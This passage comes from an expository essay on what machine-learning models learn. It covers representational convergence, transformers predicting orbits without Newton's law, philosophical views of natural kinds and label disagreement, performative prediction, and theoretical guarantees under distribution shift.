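Usama and Chang found that training made models less alike, and that models were less alike on problems they could solve than on problems they could not. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect if convergence came from a better grasp of reality. They conclude that the models take in text in a similar way, because of their common design and the statistics of language, but reason in different ways. The exception was mathematics, where models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76), perhaps because arithmetic allows few correct methods.

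These CKA scores are uncalibrated, and the hard and easy groups contain only about 200 problems each. Random lists of 3,000 numbers would score about 0.94 on 200 problems, so the absolute scores mean little. The finding about training is better supported, because neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435.

However, it doesn't explain the agreement between pictures and captions. Two untrained language models receive the same words, so both will represent similarly worded problems in similar ways. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model share no input, and a shared design is unlikely to make them put a photograph and its caption in corresponding places. That agreement must come mostly from training. It could still come from the training data rather than from the world, because people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Bangachev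 and colleagues' experiments with single words fit either source. Models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as expected if more data gives a better estimate of whatever the data contain.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether that state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always correct. Measures of similarity between models are also based on correlations, so agreement between two models doesn't determine what either one represents. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system uses it for.

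A thousand networks trained on the family album might all group the indoor photographs together. Their almost perfect agreement would not be evidence that any of them had learned what a cat is.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that matches Kepler at predicting orbits also finds Newton's law.

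Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Judged by a held-out test, the model had learned to predict planetary motion. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

To find out what it had learned, they invented the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's assumptions become visible when it has to generalise from very few examples. The probe needs a proposed world model, which specifies the state behind each input. In a simpler experiment with a counter on a row of squares, the input is a list of moves and the state is the square where the counter ends up. Starting from square 1, the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2.

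1. Give every square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a few lists of moves with the labels of their final squares.
3. Ask it for the labels of other lists.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

A network that keeps track of squares should give the same answer for any two lists that end on the same square. It should also often give different answers for lists that end on different squares, because otherwise a network could pass by always answering 0. The probe doesn't look inside the network, so it doesn't matter how the network stores the square.

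For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state, trained the network further on each, and compared it with a learner given the state directly. The network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

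They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Even for our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor. For a larger test, they trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems. The true law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Three of the five results were

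| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Each sample gave a different formula, and three of the five left out distance. The exact formulas deserve little weight, because a search program fitted to bad predictions will produce odd ones. But the learner that had the true state recovered Newton's law in every sample, so the task was possible and the search program worked.

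Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the board game Othello. These usually proposed legal moves but did poorly on the probe. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It seems to have learned what it needed for its training task, predicting legal moves, which doesn't require knowing the whole board.

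### Getting a transformer to find Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network therefore began training with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. It learned only roughly which intervals are close together, and a network with a poor map of space can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

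Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun. The network then predicted well, but it still didn't calculate the orbit from forces, as Newton did. With a simple formula, they could calculate the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions and continued the curve.

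When the network could see only the last two positions, the result reversed. The force became readable with an R² of 0.999, and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Suppose a planet's coordinate goes from 10 to 12. Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line and reach 14 next. If it reaches 13.5 instead, gravity accounts for the 0.5 difference. With just two positions, a network has to work out this correction to predict the next position accurately, and the correction is proportional to the force.

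So a general-purpose network can find Newtonian structure without anyone building in the law. But Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who didn't know the law and picked the network with the lowest test error would have picked the one that uses Kepler's method.

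The reply also relies on reading a quantity from the network's activity, which doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues' probe tests whether it would. The reply's set-up was also simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun of the same mass in every example. The reply shows that transformers don't inevitably fail in this way, but it doesn't overturn the original finding that a transformer made near-perfect predictions without learning the law.

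Systems that act can also do well with a poor model of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that use a learned model of their surroundings to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart that must balance a pole. They compared the model's internal forecast, several steps ahead, with its internal description of what then happened, and found that agents could earn high rewards even when the forecasts were poor. They also removed the parts of one agent that had learned directly from rewards, so that it planned with its forecasts alone. Its performance from camera images dropped sharply on two of three tasks, because the removed parts had been making up for the bad model.

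### What agreement and accuracy are evidence for

As with the papayas, accurate prediction on new cases from the same source shows that a network has found some regularity, but not which one. For a lone planet, the ellipse is as real as the force, and either one predicts the orbit. But if a passing object knocks the planet off course, a network that relies on the last two positions could adjust almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would still be using positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must find the mechanism to handle radically new situations.

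Agreement between networks helps with a different doubt, whether a pattern is an accident of one network or one dataset. It helps most when the datasets have different quirks. Suppose a vision model sorts photographs by a red pixel in the corner. Captions won't mention the pixel, so a language model won't support that sorting. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore more informative than agreement between two language models, though it is much lower. So far, it supports broad categories such as cats and cars better than the finer arrangement within them.

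But some coincidences appear in both photographs and text. People who photograph their cats on sofas also write about cats on sofas. Agreement between networks on existing data, like success on a held-out test, can't show that a pattern will persist when conditions change. It also can't show how much of the pattern comes from the world and how much comes from us. Photographs and sentences both come from people who already divide things into cats, cars and furniture, so networks trained on them could converge on those categories even if the categories reflected only human habit.

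## Are the categories in the labels part of the world?

A supervised learner depends on human categories even more directly than the networks in the previous section, because it gets them from its labels. If nothing makes "toxic" the right label for a new comment, no model can label that comment correctly. Quine answered Goodman that good categories follow real similarities, and philosophers have since disagreed about which categories do.

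### Four views of categories

Realists hold that some categories reflect the structure of nature rather than human interests. The chemical elements are their best example. Every atom with 26 protons is iron, and no atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nineteenth-century chemists could tell elements apart without knowing about nuclei. Whether their labels were correct depended on the number of protons, which none of them had observed.

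Few categories in biology or medicine are this tidy. Horses usually have four legs and three gaits, but a horse that loses a leg is still a horse. Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this idea to illness. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the sheath around nerve fibres. That one process explains why patients lose vision, why scans show lesions, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help and why disability increases over time. Because these features share a cause, a learner can predict one from another.

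Clusters have vague edges, so there may be no definite answer about whether some borderline cases belong. Carl Craver objects that people also have to decide where one mechanism ends and when two mechanisms count as the same. Boyd accepted that people contribute to natural kinds. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) quote his view that these kinds are features of the ways in which our practice "engages with the rest of the world".

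Conventionalists think that people draw the boundaries between categories. In 1998 the World Health Organisation and several national bodies defined "overweight" as a body mass index above 25. For someone 1.75 metres tall, the threshold is about 76.6 kilograms, but the body doesn't change in any special way at that weight. Strong conventionalists say that all categories are like this, even chemical elements, but that is hard to believe about iron. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, takes the middle position that natural kinds are the categories that would serve many agents with very different aims. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that we can't study a kind apart from the aims that lead people to refer to it.

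Whether something belongs to a category that people invented can still be a matter of fact. Once people set a cut-off for being overweight, a scale and a tape measure can show who is overweight. The philosopher Ian Hacking gives the example of "satanic ritual abuse", a category that people constructed. An investigation in Britain in the 1990s found no evidence for any of the reported cases.

Hacking himself was interested in categories that change the people in them. In *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, he describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. That number became part of the standard description, which shaped what therapists looked for. Hacking calls this the looping effect. A model trained on the early patients would have failed on the later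 ones because the diagnosis itself had changed the patients.

Tsou (2025) replies in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that Hacking generalises too quickly. A diagnosis nearly always affects the person who receives it, but it loops only if many people change in the same way, so that the criteria have to change too. Someone who learns that they have Down syndrome may see themselves differently, but they still have the extra chromosome. This seems right, and it means we have to check for looping case by case.

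### What settles a new kind of case

Many targets in machine learning combine these views.

| Target | What makes a label right | A new kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical element | the number of protons | A newly made element has a number of protons before anyone counts them. |
| Tumour grade | a scoring rule that pathologists agreed on, applied to real tissue | For a tumour that the rule doesn't cover, pathologists have to extend the rule. |
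| "Toxic" speech | the standards of some group of people | A new slang word may have no answer until the group forms a view, and groups may differ. |
| Creditworthiness | whether the borrower repays, by the lender's definition | An applicant with an unusual income gets an answer only if someone lends, and it may depend on the terms. |

Tumour grade shows how labels can divide a natural kind by convention. De Canson gives cancers as an example of diseases with a known underlying mechanism. But in the usual grading system for breast cancer, a pathologist gives each of three features of the tissue 1 to 3 points, and by convention a total of 7 means grade 2 while a total of 8 means grade 3. A hospital could avoid that cutoff by training a model to predict whether patients survive for five years. Survival is less a matter of convention, but it is a different outcome from grade and also depends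 on treatment.

### What a majority label hides

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces the assumption of a single true label through the field's standard textbooks. When annotators disagree, developers usually take a majority vote or ask someone to decide, which treats the disagreement as error.

Some labels are mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Correcting a label makes sense if someone has labelled a frog as a cat, because the image has a right label.

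Other disagreements persist after more checking. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, reviews earlier evidence that what people find offensive depends on their beliefs and identities. It also reviews evidence that people keep disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another, even as researchers collect more ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed a dataset of these sentence judgements and found that the disagreement came largely from stable habits of individual annotators, and not only from ambiguous sentences.

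A majority vote can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose five raters judge whether each of 100 comments is toxic, and the majority's answer becomes the official label. They are unanimous on 60 comments and split 3 to 2 on the other 40, but the labels don't show which comments were split.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that always matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 60 unanimous comments | 0 | 12 | 0 |
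| Errors on the 40 split comments | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Average agreement with a single rater | 81.6% | 72% | 84% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but each of A's errors matches the votes of two of the five raters, while each of B's matches none. Even the "perfect" model differs from 16% of the raters' individual votes.

The official labels also depend on who was on the panel. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would side with the majority on each split comment. A new panel of five would reach the same verdict on such a comment only about 68% of the time. If the unanimous comments stayed unanimous, the "perfect" model would score about 87% against the new panel's labels. Model A may therefore be missing 12 points only because it didn't reproduce verdicts that depended on who was on the panel.

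One alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the raters' votes. Some recent competitions use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences over all the labels. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% is at a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and a model that gives it 45% is at a distance of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The second model is closer to the votes, although it would be wrong and the first right if they were scored by accuracy.

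Matching the votes exactly isn't ideal either, since some votes are mistakes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies a task in which annotators look for arguments with an unstated part. It proposes checking whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them, because those are the most likely to be inconsistent. A rater who calls almost every insult toxic but passes one blatant insult probably made a mistake, while one who passes every insult between friends probably has a different standard.

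### Does disagreement show that there is no fact?

Yang proposes a more radical response to disagreement, which is to assume that no true target exists behind the labels and to use several inaccurate targets instead. Most research on unreliable labels assumes that a true target exists, and sceptics usually say only that it may not. Under Yang's proposal, experts and non-experts would both contribute targets, and developers would score a model by how consistent its output is with facts drawn from the whole set. Yang calls this democratic supervision and argues that it stops domain experts from having sole authority over what a model learns.

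One application is marking bicycle lanes in street photographs. Yang treats the labelers as non-experts and assumes that, for them, the true target does not exist. But the city either put a bicycle lane on that street or did not, so a true target seems to exist even if the labelers don't know what it is.

Yang's definitions raise a similar problem. Yang counts a contributed target as inaccurate because it contains only some of the facts that would characterise a reference target, but says this reference target is a formal device that need not exist and that no algorithm uses. But without a reference target, it is unclear why marking half of a bicycle lane gives a partial answer while marking a parked van gives a wrong one. Yang also allows people to assume there is no target even where one physically exists. The assumption therefore works better as a policy for projects without a trusted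 expert than as a claim about the world.

Disagreement between labelers doesn't by itself show that there is no correct label. Five radiologists may split 3 to 2 over a shadow on a scan, and a biopsy may then show that the minority was right. Agreement doesn't prove that there is a correct label either, since chemists once agreed that phlogisticated air existed. Even systematic disagreement is compatible with a single correct answer. One thermometer may always read two degrees higher than another in the same room, though the room has only one temperature.

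A better test is to ask what could resolve the disagreement. The radiologists would change their minds after a biopsy. Two raters of a comment might know everything about its author, audience and history and still disagree, because they apply different standards. In that case "Is it toxic?" may have no single answer, but "Would most members of this forum find it insulting?" does, and a survey could find it. Developers can often give their labels a fact to answer to by saying whose standard the labels express. (A later section asks the same question about human values.)

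### Can a learner find the categories by itself?

If people put the categories into the labels, we may learn little about nature from a model's success. Šekrst and Skansi (2022) argue in *Machine learning and essentialism* that any essences in supervised learning lie in the human-made targets, not in the data. They conclude that successful machine learning gives no substantial evidence that essential properties exist. For example, a model could predict people's zodiac signs from their birthdays perfectly, even though the signs are a convention.

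But a model's success can be evidence of something weaker than an essence. If a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin, two independent kinds of measurement are correlated, as we would expect of a real disease on Boyd's account. The zodiac model's success provides no such evidence, because a person's birthday defines their sign.

Another approach is to remove the labels and let a clustering algorithm sort the inputs into groups. David Watson claims that people learn to identify natural kinds through such algorithms "or something very much like them". Sterkenburg objects that someone makes the important choice, how to measure distance between inputs, before the algorithm starts.

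Suppose four photographs show a cat indoors, a dog indoors, a cat outdoors and a dog outdoors. The cats and dogs differ by 3 units on a measure of shape, and the indoor and outdoor pictures differ by 2 units of brightness. The k-means algorithm looks for the groups with the smallest total squared distance from each item to the centre of its group. With two groups, sorting by animal gives a total of 4 and sorting by setting gives 9, so the algorithm separates cats from dogs. If we measure brightness in units a tenth of the size, the difference in brightness becomes 20 units. Sorting by animal then gives 400 while sorting by setting still gives 9, so the algorithm separates indoor from outdoor pictures instead.

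Sterkenburg also points out that clustering has no clear criterion of success, and cites a proof that no clustering method can satisfy all of a short list of plausible requirements. Watson's (2023) *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* defends the more modest claim that clustering is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. In his view, the choice of distance measure is part of the algorithm, and one can judge clusters by whether they are stable and generalise.

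Mollema (2024) argues in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* that both sides go too far. Clustering can help scientists approximate natural kinds even if no method is ideal. But Watson's phrase "something very much like them" lets almost any mental process count as clustering, and everyday words don't follow natural kinds closely. For example, people use "water" for many liquids that contain a lot besides H₂O.

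Stability is a weak test, since an algorithm could find the same two groups, "indoors" and "outdoors", in sample after sample. A more informative test is whether the groups predict something the algorithm never saw. Cats and dogs, for example, also differ in their teeth, diseases and offspring. But someone has to decide which of these properties matter, so clustering still depends on the human choice it was meant to avoid.

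### When a prediction changes the answer

In Hacking's example, psychiatrists' expectations changed their patients. Economic forecasts can also change people's behaviour, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. Machine-learning researchers call it *performative prediction* when using a model changes the relation it learned.

Suppose a lender charges more interest to people who seem likely to default, and the extra cost makes some of them default. For one group of borrowers, the actual default rate is 6% plus half the predicted rate. The lender used to predict 4%, so 8% defaulted. A model trained on those records predicts 8%, and the actual rate rises to 10%. A retrained model predicts 10%, and the actual rate rises to 11%. If the lender keeps retraining, both rates approach 12%, the point at which they would match.

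The model now looks well calibrated, but it helped cause the defaults it predicts. Predicting a 0% risk for everyone in the group would give a lower average squared error. Only 6% would then default, so the error would be 0.06, compared with about 0.11 at the point where the prediction is correct.

Asking for this group's true risk makes little sense without saying how the lender will treat its members. Held-out records from before the model was in use can't reveal this problem, but new records can if they show how borrowers respond to different terms.

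### When there is no right answer yet

Conventions sometimes settle only the cases that people had in mind. Suppose a forum's moderators have labelled ten million comments as toxic or acceptable, and a classifier has been trained on those labels. Users then start posting a picture of a teapot under one another's photographs, some as a joke and some as an insult. The moderators have never discussed anything like it, and their rules and past decisions are consistent with either label. The classifier may still give the teapot a 97% probability of being toxic.

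One correctly labelled photo could settle the red-pixel case, but nobody can correctly label the teapot until the moderators decide what their standard implies. Ten million more comments from before the teapot would show more precisely how the moderators treat familiar remarks, but could not include a decision the moderators haven't made. After they decide, the model can learn the decision from new labels. Another forum with the same rules and history could decide the opposite without either forum being mistaken.

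## What can be proved when new inputs come from a different source?

The teapot comments were new to the forum's classifier, but new inputs don't always cause errors. Whether a model fails depends on what has changed since training. Theorists have proved several guarantees for models applied to a new source of data, and each assumes that something specific stays the same.

### Three kinds of shift

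Let x be an input and y its label. The training data follow a distribution P and the new data follow a distribution Q. The probability P(x, y) of a pair equals both P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of the label y given the input x. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes from P to Q.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input doesn't: P(x) ≠ Q(x) and P(y | x) = Q(y | x). For example, a new market sells mostly very soft papayas, but a papaya of a given colour and softness is as likely to be tasty as before. Existence and persistence still hold, but identification may fail, because the old papayas may not have ruled out a rule that is wrong only on very soft ones.

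In *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label does not: P(y) ≠ Q(y) and P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 10% of all patients have flu, half of those with a fever have it. In an epidemic in which 50% of patients have flu, 90% of those with a fever have it. The right forecast for a feverish patient therefore changes, even though flu patients are as likely to have a fever as before. If the input determines the label, as a clear photograph of a cat does, a rule that was always right before the shift remains right after it.

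In *concept shift*, the same input gets a different label, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). For example, a forum that used to allow swearing bans it. Each comment still has a right label, so existence holds, but persistence fails. A model that learned the old standard perfectly now mislabels some comments.

### The line of the proof that needs one distribution

The guarantee in the first section depended on the number of rules in a class. A more general version, which Aaronson and colleagues start from, replaces that number with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "tasty if the softness is between A and B" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two different softness values in all four ways, but no such rule can label the outer two of three values tasty and the middle one not tasty.

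Suppose the true rule is in the class. There is a constant C such that, with

m ≥ C × (VC dimension / ε) × ln(1/(δε))

independent training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ: every rule in the class that fits all the examples errs on at most a share ε of the distribution.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that most guarantees in statistical learning assume that the environment stays the same throughout. The proof for a finite class uses this assumption in one step: if a rule errs on more than a fraction ε of future inputs, it gets a random training example right with probability below 1 − ε. This step holds only if training examples and future inputs follow the same distribution. Otherwise, a rule could fit every training example and be wrong about every future input.

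### When a rare kind of case becomes common

One can repair that line if the two distributions overlap enough. The *weight ratio* measures the overlap. For any set E of inputs, divide its probability in training by its probability in use. The weight ratio is the lowest value this can take among sets that make up at least a share ε of use:

ρ(ε) = the minimum of P(E)/Q(E) over all sets E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

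(Strictly, the weight ratio is the greatest lower bound.) Suppose children make up 1% of a hospital's training scans and 20% of the scans in use, and nothing else changes. The weight ratio is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. A model with a training error of 1% could be wrong about every child, which would make it wrong on 20% of the scans in use. To guarantee an error of at most 5% in use, its training error must be at most 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%.

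In the repaired proof, a rule with an error of at least ε in use has an error of at least ρε in training. The rest of the proof is the same, with ρε replacing ε. For a class of 1,000 rules, a maximum error of 5% and a 1% chance of a misleading sample, the hospital needs 4,606 examples instead of 231.

A small share of unseen cases has little effect. If 1% of the cases in use are of a kind absent from training, and the rest have the same mix as before, the weight ratio for ε = 5% is still about 0.81. But if the unseen kind makes up 5% or more of the cases in use, the ratio is zero and no number of training examples is enough. The photos with a yellow corner pixel are all of an unseen kind. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cases that matter in practice are like this.

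### A bound for two different sources

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that doesn't require overlap. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users. A new user signs up and has not yet marked any messages as spam. For any rule h in the class,

error for the new user ≤ error for existing users + discrepancy + λ.

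The *error for existing users* is the share of their messages that h gets wrong, which people can estimate from held-out data.

Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of the existing users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The *discrepancy* between the two sets of email is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules.

The last term, λ, is the total error of the *best joint rule*, which is the rule in the class with the lowest total error on the two sources.

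Suppose h errs on 3% of the existing users' messages, the discrepancy is 10%, and the best joint rule errs on 1% of the existing users' messages and 2% of the new user's. The bound is 3% + 10% + 3% = 16%. The proof compares h with the best joint rule:

1. Wherever the two rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree on at most 3% + 1% = 4% of the existing users' messages.
2. By the definition of discrepancy, they disagree on at most 4% + 10% = 14% of the new user's messages.
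3. On the new user's email, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint rule or where the best joint rule is wrong. That is at most 14% + 2% = 16%.

Estimating the discrepancy requires no labels. One mixes messages from the two sources and trains a classifier to tell which source each came from, using only classifiers that mark where two rules in the class disagree. If the best one misjudges 45% of the messages from each source, the estimated discrepancy is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it makes no mistakes, the estimate is 1 and the bound is useless. Finding the best classifier usually takes far too much computation, so people use a good one instead. A worse classifier gives a smaller estimate of the discrepancy, which can make the calculated error bound too low.

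Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new user. Concept shift makes λ large. For example, if the new user treats newsletters as spam and everyone else wants them, no single rule suits both. Ben-David and colleagues assume that users mostly agree about what spam is. Raginsky and Recht prove a bound without probability, and it also has one factor that people can compute from the old and new inputs alone.

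A few labels from the new user help, because the learner can then minimise a mixture, α × (error for the new user) + (1 − α) × (error for existing users). For any rule, this mixture differs from the error for the new user by at most (1 − α) × (discrepancy + λ). In the example, α = 1/2 lowers that limit from 13% to 6.5%, but the result then depends more on a handful of messages that may be unusual. Ben-David and colleagues found that an intermediate α worked better than either source alone for classifying texts as positive or negative.

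Engineers have also tried to shrink the discrepancy by training networks to represent both sources the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the representations match, the training error is low and the rule still fails. Suppose half the patients at each of two clinics are ill, and the machine gives ill patients high readings at one clinic and low readings at the other. The readings have the same distribution at both clinics, so the discrepancy is zero. But the rule "ill if the reading is high" is always right at one clinic and always wrong at the other, and λ is 1.

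### Why "same input, same label" is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that λ is still needed under the assumption that a given input has the same label everywhere (covariate shift). Even when that assumption holds, a rule that is right in one place can be wrong in another.

In a version of their example that uses papayas, the training papayas weigh an odd number of grams, from 201 to 1,199, and none are tasty. The new papayas weigh an even number of grams, from 202 to 1,200, and all are tasty. The learner can use only rules of the form "tasty if lighter than t grams".

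- Covariate shift holds, because no weight occurs in both sources and so no weight has two different labels.
- The discrepancy is tiny. Two such rules disagree on a range of weights, and any range contains nearly equal shares of the odd and the even weights. The shares differ by at most 1 in 500.
- A rule that is right about the training papayas is wrong about every new one.

The new papayas could also have been bad, like the old ones. The learner would then have received the same data, labelled odd weights and unlabelled even ones. Whatever learning algorithm it used, its error rates in the two possible worlds would add up to 1, so the rate would be at least 50% in one of them.

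"Same input, same label" doesn't exclude the possibility that taste depends on whether a weight is odd or even, though nobody expects it to. Similarly, the emeralds examined before 2030 don't exclude "grue". To exclude such a dependence on odd and even weights, we have to assume that nearby weights have similar labels, or that some simple rule fits both sources. λ expresses the second assumption.

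A small λ isn't enough by itself either, which is a problem for *reweighting*, a common method in which the learner gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose ripeness runs from 0 to 100, and the training papayas are spread evenly over that range. Those below 70 are tasty, those from 70 to 90 are not, and those above 90 are tasty again. The rules have the form "tasty if ripeness is below t", and all the new papayas are above 90.

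| | Ordinary learner (picks t = 70) | Reweighting learner (picks t = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| New papayas are tasty | 100% error | 0% error |
| New papayas are not tasty | 0% error | 100% error |

The learner has the same information in both rows. As stated, the second row involves concept shift, because the label for papayas above 90 has changed. But if the old and new papayas above 90 never have exactly the same ripeness, as with the odd and even weights, both rows satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

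Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a small discrepancy and a small λ are enough together, but that neither is enough alone, even if covariate shift is also assumed. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two sources relate and with a small class containing a rule that is perfect on the new source. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new source, which are often easy to collect.

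These results show that some assumption must connect the sources. They don't rule out learning from another source, which people and machines do all the time, and there may be better assumptions than a small discrepancy.

### Rules that don't use what has changed

The sparsity theorem from Aaronson and colleagues allows most of the input to change arbitrarily, as long as the features that matter stay the same.

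Suppose each input has n features and the true rule f depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only rules that depend on at most k features, and d is the VC dimension of the rules it allows on any k chosen features. There is a constant C such that, with

m ≥ C × ((d + k ln n) / ε) × ln(1/(δε))

independent training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Take any allowed rule h that fits all the examples, and let A be the set of features that f or h uses. Then h errs on at most a share ε of the inputs from every new source in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training.

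The proof is short:

1. Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on the features in A.
2. Those features have the same joint distribution in both sources, so h and f disagree equally often in both.
3. The classical guarantee limits how often they disagree in the training source.

Because of the term k ln n, a learner that doesn't know in advance which features matter needs more examples, but not many more. Suppose all features are yes-or-no and k = 2. Each pair of features allows 16 rules, so 1,000 features give about 8 million rules. By the formula for finite classes, 410 examples are enough for an error ceiling of 5% and a 1% chance of a misleading sample. A million features give about 8 trillion rules, but 687 examples are enough.

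The set A must include the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true one. In the red-pixel example, the photos with a yellow pixel may show the same mix of animals as the training photos, but the rule "cat XOR pixel colour" gets every one of them wrong. The theorem covers the rule "cat" on those photos but not the XOR rule, because the XOR rule's A includes the pixel, which has changed. So two rules that fit the same examples can have guarantees for different new sources.

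The features in A must also occur in the same combinations. In the family album, f depends only on the animal and a learned rule h might depend only on the setting, so both rules are as sparse as possible. Suppose half the photos show cats indoors and half show dogs outdoors. In a new album, half the animals are still cats and half the photos are still indoors, but the animal is independent of the setting. Each feature has the same distribution as before, but their joint distribution has changed, and h is wrong half the time.

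The theorem does not require an exact match. If the weight ratio on A is at least r, the learner needs roughly 1/r times as many examples. Another version covers labels that no allowed rule fits perfectly. In that version, A now combines the features of h with those of the best joint rule. A learner that picks the rule with the lowest training error has an error of at most (opt + λ)/r + ε on the new source, where opt is the lowest error that any allowed rule achieves on the training source. With opt = 2%, λ = 5% and r = 1/2, this bound is 14% plus ε.

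The older results give no useful guarantee for the yellow-pixel photos. The weight ratio over whole photos is zero. The discrepancy is 1 even if the class contains only single-feature rules, because one of those rules is "the pixel is yellow", which never disagrees with the rule "always no" in training and always disagrees with it afterwards. The sparsity theorem doesn't depend on rules that the learner didn't choose, so the changed pixel doesn't matter if the learner chose "cat". The theorem therefore explains why many drastic changes to an input do no harm, which the discrepancy bound can't explain.

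### When the features are mixed together

Suppose a thermometer and a pressure gauge feed a recorder that stores only the sum and the difference of their readings. A rule that depends on temperature alone must now use both stored numbers, since temperature is half of their total. The rule is no longer sparse in terms of the recorded inputs, even though nothing about the world has changed. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in a similar way.

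Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx). W is a table of weights that turns the n stored numbers into k weighted sums, and g computes the answer from those sums alone. Such a rule depends on a *subspace* with k dimensions. In the example, k is 1 and the weighted sum is the temperature. A learned rule carries over to a new source if the weighted sums used by the learned rule and the correct rule have the same joint distribution there as in the original source. Everything else about the inputs may change, and the result no longer depends on which coordinates the recorder uses.

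With this freedom, the learner needs more data. There are infinitely many possible weighted sums, so the choices can't be counted as they can with features. For rules built from a fixed number of polynomial conditions, the VC dimension grows in proportion to n, while for sparse rules the data needed for the search grows with ln n. For a million stored numbers and k = 1, that means a million compared with about 14. Aaronson and colleagues show that the growth with n is unavoidable.

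The function g also has to be reasonably simple. If g were a fixed function that alternated between 0 and 1 on successive intervals, a learner could fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs by choosing the right weighted sum. Fitting the examples would then be no evidence that a rule is right.

### Do the conditions hold in practice?

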